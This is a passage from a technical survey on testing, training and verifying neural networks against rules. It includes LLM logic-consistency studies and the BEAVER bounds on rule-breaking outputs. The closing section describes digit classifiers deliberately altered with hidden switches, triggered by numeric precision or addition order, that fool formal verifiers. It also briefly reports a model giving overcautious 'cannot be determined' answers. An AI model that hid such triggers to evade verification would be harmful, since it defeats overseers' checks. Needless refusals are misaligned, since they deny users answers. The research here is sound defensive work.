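Coverage may still be useful. In the 2022 experiments, retraining with the gradient methods did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven methods had found, so the two approaches probably reveal different kinds of error. But a high coverage score is weak evidence that a network is correct. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers and lists the relation between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. According to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have hardly explored neuron coverage for transformer language models.

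### Metamorphic relations

Whichever inputs testers choose, they need some way to recognise a wrong answer. Wan and Wang had accepted answers for all their questions, but writing such a key is expensive. A metamorphic relation avoids this by linking the outputs on two related inputs. It has the form

if R(x, x′), then S(f(x), f(x′))

where R describes how the inputs are related and S how the outputs must be. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still check that a program gives the same result for 0.7 and π − 0.7. Monotonicity and symmetry, described earlier, are also metamorphic relations.

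Tsong Yueh Chen and two colleagues described metamorphic testing for ordinary programs in a 1998 technical report. CheckList, a 2020 framework, applied similar ideas to language models. It organises tests by capability and test type, and includes edits to the input that should not change the answer, such as a typing error in a question.

Changing words can also change what a sentence means, however. "My car has four wheels" implies "I own a car", but if a program replaces "car" in the first sentence with "vehicle", the conclusion no longer follows. A model that then changes its answer is right to do so. Logic supplies safer relations, because a proof can establish that two statements are equivalent:

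| Relation | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Contrapositive | All birds can fly. | Anything that cannot fly is not a bird. |
| Double negation | Tweety can fly. | It is not the case that Tweety cannot fly. |
| Renaming of symbols | All birds can fly. Tweety is a bird. | All P are Q. The object a is a P. |

The tester must apply a renaming throughout the premises and the conclusion. None of these changes affects whether the conclusion follows from the premises, so if a model's answers differ before and after a change, at least one of them is wrong. The tester doesn't need to know which one to detect the error.

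### Language models and equivalent logic problems

In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used 20 such relations to test six language models. Ten relations rewrite a formula, two rename symbols, five change the set of premises and three change the conclusion. To avoid accidental changes in meaning, they rewrote the logical formula behind each problem and then had a language model translate the result into English. The models had to answer "true", "false" or "unknown". Zhou and colleagues sampled 3,091 of the 76,298 possible pairs of problems.

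| Model | Different answers within a pair | Original problem right | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 20.8% | 73.5% | 61.0% |
| o4-mini | 22.1% | 69.4% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 24.7% | 69.9% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 25.4% | 65.4% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.8% | 73.3% | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 29.4% | 72.4% | 56.7% |

Comparing the two answers in a pair also misses errors when the model gives the same wrong answer to both versions. GPT-5.2 did this in 16.4% of pairs, and the share ranged from 14 to 22% across the six models. GPT-5.2 got both versions right in 56.8% of pairs and only the original right in 16.5%. In the other 10.3%, it got the original wrong and then gave a different answer to the second version.

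Changes to the conclusion caused the most disagreement, 33.8% on average, followed by renaming with 33.1%. In one case, a model correctly answered "true" to a problem about text summarisation, but "unknown" after abstract symbols replaced the meaningful terms. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on familiar words rather than logical structure.

Few users would write some of the rewritten problems, though. One relation adds a false alternative to the conclusion, as in "TikTok has chat features or video features, or five times five equals one," which makes no logical difference. Changes to the premises, such as reordering them or repeating one, are closer to ordinary use. They caused disagreement in 16.3% of pairs, which is lower but still high for changes that should make no difference.

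Translation errors could also produce false alarms. Another language model screened 360 of the reported disagreements and flagged 54. People checked the flagged cases and found four mistranslations and one misread answer, or 1.4% of the sample. The true figure could be higher if the screening model missed some errors. Random sampling could also cause disagreements. Zhou and colleagues turned it off for four of the models, but o4-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner don't allow this, so some of these two models' disagreements might have occurred even with identical questions.

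Users can add their own relations to the software. The program applies each new relation to five sample formulas and uses the solver Z3 to check that each result is equivalent to the original (Zhou, Fang and Zheng, 2026, *LGMT*, a second paper with the same short title). This should catch most mistakes, but five examples cannot prove that a relation always preserves meaning.

In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) used much easier questions and found a wider range of results. They wrote 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four reformulations. One base question states that rain always makes the ground wet and that it is raining now, and asks whether the ground is wet. The contrapositive version begins "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." Another version asks whether the ground is not wet,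 so the right answer changes to "no". A family counts as consistent only if the model gets all five questions right.

| Model | Base question right | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 98.7% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 98.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.7% | 86.6% |
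| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 94.0% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.7% | 96.9% |

The three middle columns appear to give the share of families in which the model's answer to each version agreed with its answer to the base question, whether or not both were right. If GPT-5.4-mini had answered each version correctly 98.9% of the time, with independent errors, it would have got all five right in about 95% of families, but it did so in 60.3%. Rewriting a question in the passive voice made almost no difference, so most of the model's errors came from the logical changes rather than the new wording.

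More reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini a lot, while GPT-5.4's total score stayed the same. GPT-5.4's score on questions with stacked negations rose from 50% to 94%, but its score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%. In that second category, it answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions, and Gu and Chen counted all of these answers as wrong. They attribute these answers to excessive caution. Ambiguous questions might be another cause, since 24 of the 50 base questions also got this answer. For instance, "all dragons breathe fire" implies that some dragon breathes fire only if dragons exist.

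Here the score also differs from a metamorphic test. A model that answered "cannot be determined" to all five versions would fail Gu and Chen's test without contradicting itself. Their measure requires an answer key, but it catches consistent errors that LGMT's comparison of pairs would miss.

The two sets of percentages are therefore not directly comparable. o4-mini did well on Gu and Chen's short questions but gave different answers in 22% of LGMT's pairs, which use harder problems. Gu and Chen ran their tests in April 2026, and companies have released stronger models since, so neither study measures what current models can do. But the problem has not disappeared in newer models, since Qwen3.8-27B showed it in the negation test described earlier.

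### A guaranteed bound for one prompt

All these tests look at one answer per question, but a language model can usually give many. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one at random. A model can therefore pass a test and break the rule the next time it gets the same prompt. Sampling more answers gives a statistical estimate of the probability that an answer obeys the rule, with confidence limits like those for a held-out test. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates guaranteed limits on that probability.

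The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. BEAVER explores the tree as follows:

1. Start with the empty answer, which has probability 1.
2. Select the most probable piece of text not yet dealt with. If it is a complete answer, check it against the rule. Otherwise, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token.
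3. Add up the probabilities of the complete answers found so far. The total for those that obey the rule is the lower limit. The upper limit is 1 minus the total for those that break it.
4. Repeat until every remaining piece is less probable than a chosen tolerance, or until the budget runs out.

For example, suppose the rule forbids revealing an email address. The model begins its answer with "No" with probability 0.6, with "Sure" with probability 0.3 and with something else with probability 0.1. After "No" it stops with probability 0.9, so the complete answer "No", which obeys the rule, has probability 0.54. After "Sure" it gives the address and stops with probability 0.8, so that answer, which breaks the rule, has probability 0.24. The probability of obeying the rule is between 0.54 and 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. The remaining 0.22 belongs to answers that BEAVER has not yet explored.

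These limits are correct whenever the search stops. The search extends the most probable piece first. Because a longer text is never more probable than its beginning, this order reaches everything above the tolerance without extending anything below it. No other method that extends one piece at a time can reach the same tolerance in fewer runs of the model.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, using 300 prompts for each. The rules prohibited leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. They called a prompt risky if the model's probability of obeying the rule was certain to be below 0.9, and safe if it was certain to be at least 0.9. Of the toxicity prompts, 281 were risky for Gemma-3-12B, one was safe and 18 were undecided. For Qwen3-4B, 54 were risky, 142 were safe and 104 were undecided. Checking one prompt took about two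 minutes.

For toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method that draws random answers and adds up their probabilities. That method is a weak baseline, because a repeated answer adds nothing to the total and a rare one adds almost nothing. An ordinary statistical test would do much better. For example, if a model's true violation rate were 10% or less, the chance of seeing at least 10 violations in 30 random answers would be below one in a thousand. BEAVER's advantage over such a test is that its bounds on the violation rate are certain, which matters most when violations are rare.

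The limits hold only under the exact conditions used to calculate them. A program checks whether each answer follows the rule, so toxic text that it fails to recognise counts as harmless. Answers could have at most 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the other two, and the tree grows quickly with length. For models that reason at length before answering, Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sampled the reasoning and bounded only the answer that follows it. In the code task, they examined cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check. The final answer still provably had more than a 10% chance of being insecure in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other.

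Each result also applies to a single prompt. To draw conclusions about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues combined ordinary requests with instructions that try to make the model misbehave, and drew 300 of these combinations at random for each task. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the combinations in the privacy task are risky for every one of the five models. The limits for each prompt are certain, but the estimate for the whole collection is statistical. Sampling may be unnecessary, since there are at most 50 requests, with 100 to 200 instructions for each. At the reported speed of 300 prompts in under 25 minutes, checking every combination for one task would take less than a day.

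Mohsenvand's arithmetic model has only a few thousand possible inputs, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens, too many for a similar effort to cover. A bound for one prompt also does not carry over to a rewording, since the models in the LGMT experiments often changed their answers when only the form of a question changed.

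## Training a network to obey a rule

The methods described so far test whether a finished network obeys a rule, or prove that it does. Developers can also use the rule during training. Most methods that do this penalise violations, but the finished network may still break the rule. Others enforce the rule by giving the network a final step that cannot produce a forbidden output.

### Turning a rule into a loss

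Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which normally measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. To train for a rule as well, a developer translates the rule into a second loss and adds the two. For the rule that f(x) is at most 1, the obvious choice is

max(0, f(x) − 1)

This is 0 wherever the rule holds, and 0.3 where f(x) = 1.3.

A differentiable logic translates a rule that combines several conditions, using comparisons and words such as "and" and "or", into a loss that training can reduce. DL2, a logic from 2019, turns "s is at most t" into the loss max(0, s − t). It adds the losses of conditions joined by "and" and multiplies the losses of those joined by "or". Because these losses are never negative, a sum of two is zero only if both are zero, and a product is zero only if at least one is. The DL2 loss at any one input is therefore zero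 exactly when the combined condition holds there.

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, propose a different translation, QLL. It turns "s is at most t" into s − t without cutting it off at zero, so a negative loss means that the condition holds with room to spare. If two conditions have losses a and b, the loss for "and" is

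(1/p) log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

and the loss for "or" is

−(1/p) log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb))

These are smooth approximations of the maximum and minimum of the two losses, and they become more accurate as p increases. The table shows the results when the network breaks both conditions, one by 0.2 and the other by 0.5.

| Translation | Loss for "and" | Loss for "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum and minimum | 0.5 | 0.2 |
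| DL2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| QLL, p = 1 | 1.05 | −0.35 |

The choice of how to combine the two violations affects how much weight each gets in training. With the maximum, training reduces only the larger violation, 0.5, until the two are equal. DL2's sum gives both the same weight. QLL with p = 5 gives 82% of the weight to the larger violation and 18% to the smaller.

Fuzzy logics give each statement a truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). In Łukasiewicz logic, the truth value of "A and B" is max(0, A + B − 1). If A is 0.5 and B is 0.4, the result is 0, and a small increase in either leaves it at 0. The result therefore doesn't indicate which way to change the weights during training.

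Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no formula for "and" can meet three desirable requirements at once: "A and A" has the same loss as A, the grouping of conditions does not matter, and an improvement in any condition reduces the loss. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) uses a proof assistant to compare six logics on properties like these. DL2's sum fails the first requirement because "A and A" has twice the loss of A. QLL also fails the first, but only by log(2)/p, which is 0.14 for p = 5. STL, a logic from control engineering, fails the second, and the maximum fails the third.

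The translations differ even more for "if A, then B". If A has a truth value of 0.8 and B has 0.4, the result is 0.4 in Gödel logic, 0.5 in product logic and 0.6 in Łukasiewicz logic. All three give 1 whenever B is at least as true as A. QLL subtracts the loss of A from the loss of B, so it also compares degrees of truth and differs from the ordinary meaning of "if". When A has a loss of −2 and B a loss of −1, both statements hold, but QLL gives the implication a loss of 1, as though it were false. DL2 has no formula for "if". When A concerns only the input, developers can avoid the problem by training for B on the inputs where A holds.

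### When a low loss means that the rule holds

A DL2 loss of exactly zero proves that the network obeys the rule at the inputs tested. A small positive average is ambiguous, because an average of 0.001 over 10,000 inputs could come from a loss of 0.001 at every input or a loss of 10 at one input and zero at the rest.

With QLL, a loss of zero or less for "A and B" guarantees that the network meets both conditions, because the smooth version is never below the larger of the two losses. A loss of zero or less for "A or B" does not guarantee that the network meets at least one. In the last row of the table, the loss is −0.35 although the network breaks both conditions.

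The larger gap is between the training inputs and the rest of the domain. The exclusive-or network with the added spike has zero loss at all four corners of the unit square, but its output at (0.4, 1) is 2.6, above the rule's limit of 1. Developers therefore look for violations during training. In projected gradient descent, a program starts at some input and repeatedly moves it in the direction that increases the rule's loss. If a step leaves the permitted region, the program moves the input back to the nearest permitted point. Training then reduces the loss at the input the search found, a method known as adversarial training.

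The search can miss violations, and the translation affects how often. At (0.31, 1), the network with the spike outputs 0.89, so the rule holds there. DL2's loss is zero at and around that point, so the search has no direction to follow. QLL's loss, 0.89 − 1 = −0.11, increases to the right and leads the search to the violation. At (0.2, 1), however, QLL's loss increases to the left, so the search moves away from the spike.

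The rule in the loss sometimes differs slightly from the rule the network is meant to obey. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) warn in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that researchers have found such mismatches even for simple robustness rules. For example, one version of robustness forbids any score from changing by more than 0.05, and another forbids the chosen class from changing. A network that scores two classes at 0.51 and 0.49 can obey the first version and break the second. Cordeiro and colleagues recommend writing the rule once, in a language that software can translate into both a loss and a question for a verifier.

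### Handwritten digits and a gliding drone

Most research on such losses concerned small changes to images. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, extended the approach to any rule whose domain consists of boxes, in which each input has a fixed lower and upper limit. The training loss is

λ × (prediction loss) + (1 − λ) × (largest rule loss found in the box)

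where λ balances the two aims. The program sets this balance automatically and uses projected gradient descent to search the box.

The first experiment used a network that reads handwritten digits. The rule allowed no score to change by more than 0.05 when each pixel changes by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. After ordinary training, the network read 99.3% of the test images correctly. It obeyed the rule for 85.6% of random changes but only 0.5% of the changes the search chose. After training with DL2, it obeyed the rule for 92.4% of the chosen changes, and its accuracy fell to 97.0%. Training with a fuzzy logic instead gave nearly the same result on the rule (92.2%) but reduced accuracy to 86.3%.

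The second network controls a simulated glider modelled on the flying seed of the Javan cucumber. It receives six measurements of speed, angle and position, and shifts the glider's centre of mass so that it follows a straight descending path. The output ranges from 0.181 to 0.193, and higher values pitch the glider down. Flinkow and colleagues trained a separate network for each of four rules:

1. Far above the path, the output must be at least 0.187.
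2. Close to the path and at a suitable angle, it must be between 0.184 and 0.19.
3. Slightly above the path, pitching down quickly and moving fast, it must be at most 0.187.
4. Close to the path, the output may change by at most 0.3 times the change in the input.

| Rule | Ordinary training, random inputs | Ordinary training, attacked inputs | DL2, random inputs | DL2, attacked inputs | Prediction error with DL2 |
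|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.9% | 34.4% | 100% | 98.4% | 1.8 times higher |
| 2 | 23.4% | 0% | 100% | 95.3% | 2.9 times higher |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95.3% | 3.4 times higher |
| 4 | 57.8% | 0% | 100% | 71.9% | 5.1 times higher |

The percentages show how often the network obeyed the rule. For the fourth rule, fuzzy logic did better under attack (93.8%), but its prediction error was six times the original. Some loss of precision is natural for such a rule, because the easiest way to obey it is to give the same output everywhere.

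The improvement is large, but none of these figures is a proof. All the percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 test inputs. If so, by the formula for clean tests, a network that scores 100% on random inputs could still have a failure rate of almost 5%. The third rule may also contain an error. As printed, it defines "moving fast" as a forward speed of at most −0.3 metres per second, but the listed range for that speed starts at 0.97.

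### Surviving an attack and passing a proof

In the 2026 experiments with QLL, Flinkow and colleagues also gave the trained networks to the verifier Marabou. They compared QLL with DL2, STL and four fuzzy logics, though they did not test every logic on every rule. They kept the networks small, with two convolutional layers of four and eight channels, so that the proofs would be feasible. Each result is an average over five training runs.

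One rule applied to photographs of clothing and footwear. If an image shows clothing, its correct class must score at least as high as every footwear class, and if it shows footwear, at least as high as every clothing class, even when each pixel changes by up to 0.1. This rule still allows the network to confuse a shirt with a coat. Another rule required a digit's correct class to keep the highest score when each pixel changes by up to 0.2. For each network, the table gives the share of test images on which an attack failed to break the rule and the share on which Marabou proved the rule.

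| Training | Accuracy | Survived attack with its own loss | Survived attack with QLL loss | Proved | Undecided after 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes, no rule | 87.4% | – | 35.8% | 19.0% | 1.8% |
| Clothes, DL2 | 86.9% | 99.8% | 61.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| Clothes, STL | 87.0% | 99.8% | 58.3% | 28.4% | 34.4% |
| Clothes, QLL (p = 1) | 84.4% | 99.4% | same loss | 97.4% | 2.0% |
| Digits, no rule | 97.6% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
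| Digits, DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| Digits, Gödel logic | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Digits, QLL (p = 5) | 96.1% | 67.7% | same loss | 46.0% | 30.0% |

A network can survive nearly every attack and still break the rule. The digit network trained with Gödel logic survived 94.7% of attacks that used the Gödel loss but only 0.3% of those that used the QLL loss, so the Gödel attack had missed violations. Marabou proved the rule for none of the images. For the clothing network trained with DL2, the attack found a counterexample for 0.2% of the images, while Marabou found one for about 32% of the sample it checked.

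A third rule helps explain why QLL does better. It requires the correct class to score at least 0.7 when each pixel of a digit changes by up to 0.1. The rule contains no "and" or "or", so QLL and STL give the same loss, and DL2's loss differs only in being cut off at zero. Marabou proved the rule for 93.4% of images with QLL or STL and 24.2% with DL2. Flinkow and colleagues suggest that a loss without the cut-off helps because it keeps guiding both the search and the training after the rule holds, which matches the behaviour near the spike.

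QLL tied with STL on the third rule, so Flinkow and colleagues go too far when they say that QLL was consistently better than every other logic. They also trained networks on photographs of dice, with the rule that a network may never report two opposite faces as visible. The best settings of QLL and STL were almost equal on this rule, with 82.9% and 82.4% proved. The results also varied a lot between runs, and the 46.0% for digits has a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The 97.4% for clothes is the best of four settings of p, although the other three all reached at least 87%.

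Training with QLL therefore makes a later proof much more likely to succeed for some rules, but the proof is still needed because Flinkow and colleagues have no theorem showing that a low training loss guarantees that the network obeys the rule. Such a theorem would be useful, since the proofs took almost nine days of computing and the training took less than four.

### Training on counterexamples

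If a verifier finds a counterexample, developers can use it to improve the network. The full loop is as follows:

1. Train the network on the data and the rule.
2. Ask a verifier whether the rule holds on the whole domain.
3. If the verifier proves the rule, stop.
4. If it finds a counterexample, add that input to the training data, with the correct output or with a penalty for breaking the rule. Then return to step 1.
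5. If it runs out of time, allow more time, divide the domain or change the network, because there is neither a proof nor a new example to learn from.

In practice, a fast search usually supplies the counterexamples, and developers run the slower verifier only when the search stops finding any.

On a finite domain of N inputs, the loop must end if each round of training corrects every counterexample found so far. Each later counterexample must then be a new input, and there are only N inputs.

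On a continuous domain, correcting violations one point at a time may never end. If a network's output is too high around x = 0.4, training might lower it only very close to 0.4 and leave violations at 0.39 and 0.41. The next two rounds could fix those and leave others between them, and so on.

The loop must end if the network's output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs and each repair brings the output at least m below the limit. Every input within a distance of m/L of a repaired one then also obeys the rule, so the next counterexample must be farther away. If m/L is 0.1 on the unit square, measuring distance by the larger of the two coordinate differences, there can be at most 100 counterexamples, because the square divides into 100 cells of side 0.1 and no cell can contain two of them. For an image with 784 pixels, the same argument allows up to 10⁷⁸⁴ counterexamples,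 so it does not guarantee that the loop will end in a practical amount of time.

Both arguments assume that training corrects every known counterexample and never undoes an earlier repair, but real training often falls short of this. When Lee and colleagues added lists of identical numbers to the training data for sorting, the network got those lists right but made more errors overall. If the data contain examples that break the rule, or if the network is too small, there may also be no weights that both fit the data and obey the rule.

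Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, point out that the loop also typically needs a specially designed starting point, and that the finished network may be hard to verify even if it obeys the rule. Training on individual points does not push the weights towards values for which a verifier can compute tight limits.

### Certified training

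Certified training includes the verifier's limits in the loss. For a whole region of inputs, it computes an upper limit on the rule's loss, using bound propagation, and adjusts the weights to reduce that limit. This differs from adversarial training in which side of the true value it works from:

loss at the worst input found ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ computed upper limit

Adversarial training reduces the largest violation of the rule that a search finds, which can be zero even when the true worst violation is large. Certified training reduces a calculated upper limit on the worst violation. Once that limit is zero or less, the rule holds on the whole input region, apart from rounding errors. Calculating the limit takes ordinary steps such as matrix multiplication, so the training program can calculate how each weight affects it.

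The drawback is that the network also has to compensate for looseness in the limit. The exclusive-or network already obeys the rule that its output must not exceed 1 on the unit square, but interval bounds give a limit of 2. Suppose training can multiply the output by a factor c. The interval limit is then 2c, so bringing it down to 1 requires c = 0.5. The network would then output 0.5 for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), where the right answer is 1.

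Tighter limits remove this conflict, and one way to get them is to divide the square into four quarters. In the upper left quarter, x₁ is at most 0.5 and x₂ is at least 0.5, so the first unit is always off, the second is at most 1, and the interval limit is 1. In the lower left quarter, neither unit can exceed 0.5, so the limit is again 1. The other two quarters are mirror images of these. The interval limits on the four quarters therefore prove the rule for the original network.

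Li and colleagues describe how to do this during training:

1. Keep a list of boxes that together cover the domain, and compute a limit for each.
2. Average the amounts by which these limits break the rule, and train the network to reduce the average.
3. If training cannot bring a box's limit below the threshold, replace the box with two smaller ones.
4. Optionally, also search each box for counterexamples and penalise them.

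Developers train controllers to obey rules, and a typical one is stability. One way to prove stability is to find an energy function that is zero at the target state and positive at every other state. If each step of the controller reduces the energy by at least a fixed fraction and the system stays within the checked region, the system approaches the target. For example, if every step halves the distance to the target, the squared distance can serve as the energy function, because it falls to a quarter of its value each time. Developers can train the controller and the energy function together, since both are networks and the rule concerns their combination.

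For a simulated quadrotor that moves in two dimensions, Li and colleagues report that a model from certified training was five times faster to verify than one from the counterexample loop. They don't give the running times, so the difference could be seconds or hours. The figure measures only verification time, not whether the certified model flies better or is stable in a larger region.

Training an image classifier to obey a rule can greatly reduce its accuracy when the rule covers larger changes. Among the specially trained classifiers in the 2026 verification competition, described earlier, the one for larger pixel changes was much less accurate than the one for barely visible changes. Some of that loss comes from the stricter rule itself, and some may come from loose limits, as in the exclusive-or example. The accuracy figures alone don't show how much is due to each.

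### Outputs that cannot break the rule

Some rules are easy to build into the network. If the output must not exceed 1, the last step can return min(f(x), 1). If it must lie between 0.181 and 0.193, as in the glider, the last step can compute

0.181 + 0.012 × s(z)

where s is a function that always lies between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic, no choice of the other weights can then break the rule, and nobody needs a verifier to establish this.

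Another rule for the dice photographs requires the network to report exactly one face from each opposite pair (1 and 6, 2 and 5, 3 and 4), because only one of the two can be visible. Training with QLL led to a proof that the network obeyed this rule for only 14.7% of the test images. A different output step could guarantee it for every image by reporting the higher-scoring face in each pair, with a fixed choice for ties. The network could still report the wrong face.

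More general layers handle more complicated rules. Flinkow and colleagues list four in their 2025 overview. CCN+ builds logical constraints into the output layer, and the Semantic Probabilistic Layer combines logical rules with exact probability calculations. The Disjunctive Refinement Layer allows several separate regions of permitted outputs, such as "below 2 or above 5". The Probabilistic Algebraic Layer also handles non-convex regions, where a straight line between two permitted points may pass through forbidden ones.

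An output layer can enforce only conditions it can check from its inputs. The first glider rule, for instance, applies far above the path, so the layer must receive the glider's position as well as the proposed output. Where the rule applies, the layer can then raise any output below 0.187 to that value. However, the output may jump where the rule starts to apply, which could break a smoothness rule like the fourth one.

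A layer that receives one output at a time cannot enforce a rule about two inputs, such as monotonicity or local robustness. To guarantee such a rule, the whole network needs a suitable structure. The tractor network described earlier, for example, achieves symmetry by processing both the scene and its mirror image. A layer also cannot guarantee the correct answer unless it can compute that answer itself, in which case the rest of the network is unnecessary.

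Enforcement can also hide errors. If the spiked network's output of 2.6 becomes 1, the result obeys the rule but is no more likely to be right. The error may also be harder to correct through training. Wherever min(f(x), 1) cuts off the output, a small change in f doesn't change the result, so a loss computed from the result has zero gradient with respect to the weights at that input.

### A checksum that training could not find

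All the methods that penalise violations rely on the gradient, which measures how small changes in the weights affect the loss. For some rules, possibly including the card-number checksum, the gradient contains almost no useful information, even when the network is large enough to compute the rule exactly.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained networks with the same design as the written network, which is exact on all 10¹⁶ strings. They tried three learning rates, two widths (the original and four times that), and starting with easier examples. In the final runs, each network trained on 10.24 million fresh numbers, balanced between valid and invalid. The networks classified between 49.3% and 51.0% of the test numbers correctly, which is no better than guessing. The written solution needs only 147 of the 192 hidden units, so the trained networks were large enough to implement the rule.

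A training run can also fail because of poor settings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues once claimed that training could not find the Sudoku rule, but withdrew the claim after networks trained with better settings scored 100% on every kind of grid they tested. So when training failed on the checksum, they also looked for a mathematical reason.

The theorem is about a family of checksums that work like the card-number checksum but can double the digits at any chosen positions. Each choice of positions defines one scheme.

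According to the first part of the theorem, an incomplete set of digits gives no information about validity. If 15 of the 16 digits of a random string are known, exactly one of the ten possible values for the last digit makes the total a multiple of 10, so the chance that the string is valid is still one in ten. A network therefore cannot start with a rough rule based on a few digits and refine it, which is how training often makes progress.

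The second part shows that similar schemes give almost unrelated answers. Each scheme accepts 10% of random strings, so two unrelated schemes would both accept 1%. Now take two schemes that differ in one position. They agree on a valid string only if the digit there contributes the same amount either way, which is true of 0 and 9. Both schemes therefore accept 10% × 20% = 2% of strings. In general, if two schemes differ in k positions and agree in at least one, the share that both accept is

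0.01 + 0.05 × 0.2ᵏ

For k = 8, this is 1.0000128%.

The third part applies this to training with a squared error. The gradient depends on the scheme only through the average of

(label − 0.1) × (effect of the weights on the output)

where the label is 1 for a valid string and 0 for an invalid one. Since the labels from different schemes are almost uncorrelated, the second factor cannot be strongly correlated with many of them at once. For nearly all schemes, the average is close to zero and the gradient is nearly the same. More precisely, take a set of M schemes that all treat one position alike and differ from one another in at least d positions. The variance of the gradient across the set is at most

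G² × (0.09/M + 0.05 × 0.2ᵈ)

where G limits the typical effect of the weights on the output. As strings get longer, M can grow exponentially and d in proportion to the length, so the variance shrinks exponentially if G doesn't grow too fast. The gradient then says very little about which checksum produced the labels.

The theorem is about telling the members of a family apart, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained on one fixed member, the card-number checksum. As they note, the theorem therefore does not prove that training must fail on the checksum. A training program that happened to start near the right weights could succeed.

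The bound is also not extremely small for 16 digits. Across all 32,768 schemes that double the first digit, the same argument limits the gradient's typical difference from the average to about 0.5% of G. The true difference may be far smaller, but the bound alone doesn't rule out a usable signal in 10 million examples.

The theorem also assumes uniformly random digits, whereas half of the training numbers were valid. Of the invalid numbers, 80% came from changing a single digit, and for these an incomplete set of digits still gives no information about whether a number is valid. The other 20% came from swapping two neighbouring digits, which leaves only a tiny clue: the two digits at a given pair of neighbouring places are equal about 0.1 percentage points less often than in valid numbers.

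To match the theorem's conditions more closely, Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the training with uniformly random digits and a squared error. The networks gave a valid string a higher score than an invalid one 49.9 to 50.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Together with the theorem, this result makes a lack of signal the most plausible explanation.

The difficulty comes from training on final answers alone. If the data also included the running total after each digit, a network could learn the checksum one step at a time. Only the last digit of the total matters, so the network would have to learn just 200 cases, one for each combination of 10 totals, 10 new digits and two kinds of position.

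## What a proof does not cover

Verifiers prove that a mathematical description of a network follows a rule. The network that runs on a computer can behave differently, partly because computers round numbers.

### The order of addition

As in the earlier 32-bit example, the order of addition can change a sum. Just above 2⁵³, the common 64-bit format can represent only even whole numbers, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. Computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right therefore gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives the correct answer, 1.

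Verifiers also have to round, so carefully designed ones round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The resulting range always contains the exact answer, but it may not contain the answer a particular machine computes. Suppose a unit computes the sum above, and the rule is that its output must be at least 0.5. A verifier that computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gets exactly 1 without rounding and proves the rule. But on a machine that adds 1 to 2⁵³ first, the unit outputs 0 and breaks the rule.

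The proof covers the ideal network, which uses exact numbers, but not the one that runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the ideal network, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the machine can produce. It proves that if a machine may add in any order, interval bounds computed in one order can miss an output that another order produces. A verifier that used exact numbers could miss such outputs too, because it would still analyze the ideal network. In the example, the verifier has to follow the machine's order. The range for 2⁵³ + 1 is then 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2, so the final range is 0 to 2, which includes both results.

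To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues altered a network that classifies handwritten digits. They added a few units that switch the network to wrong answers depending on the precision of the numbers or the order of addition. Each altered network classifies 98.11% of the test images correctly with the switch off and 0.11% with it on. One of them, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, classified 98.11% correctly when given ten images at a time and 0.11% when given one.

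Researchers tested eight well-known verifiers, in ten set-ups, on altered networks. A set-up failed if it certified an altered network as robust on at least one of 100 images.

| What triggers the wrong answers | Where they occurred | Set-ups that failed |
|---|---|---|
| A precision the verifier did not use | on any machine with that precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
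| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

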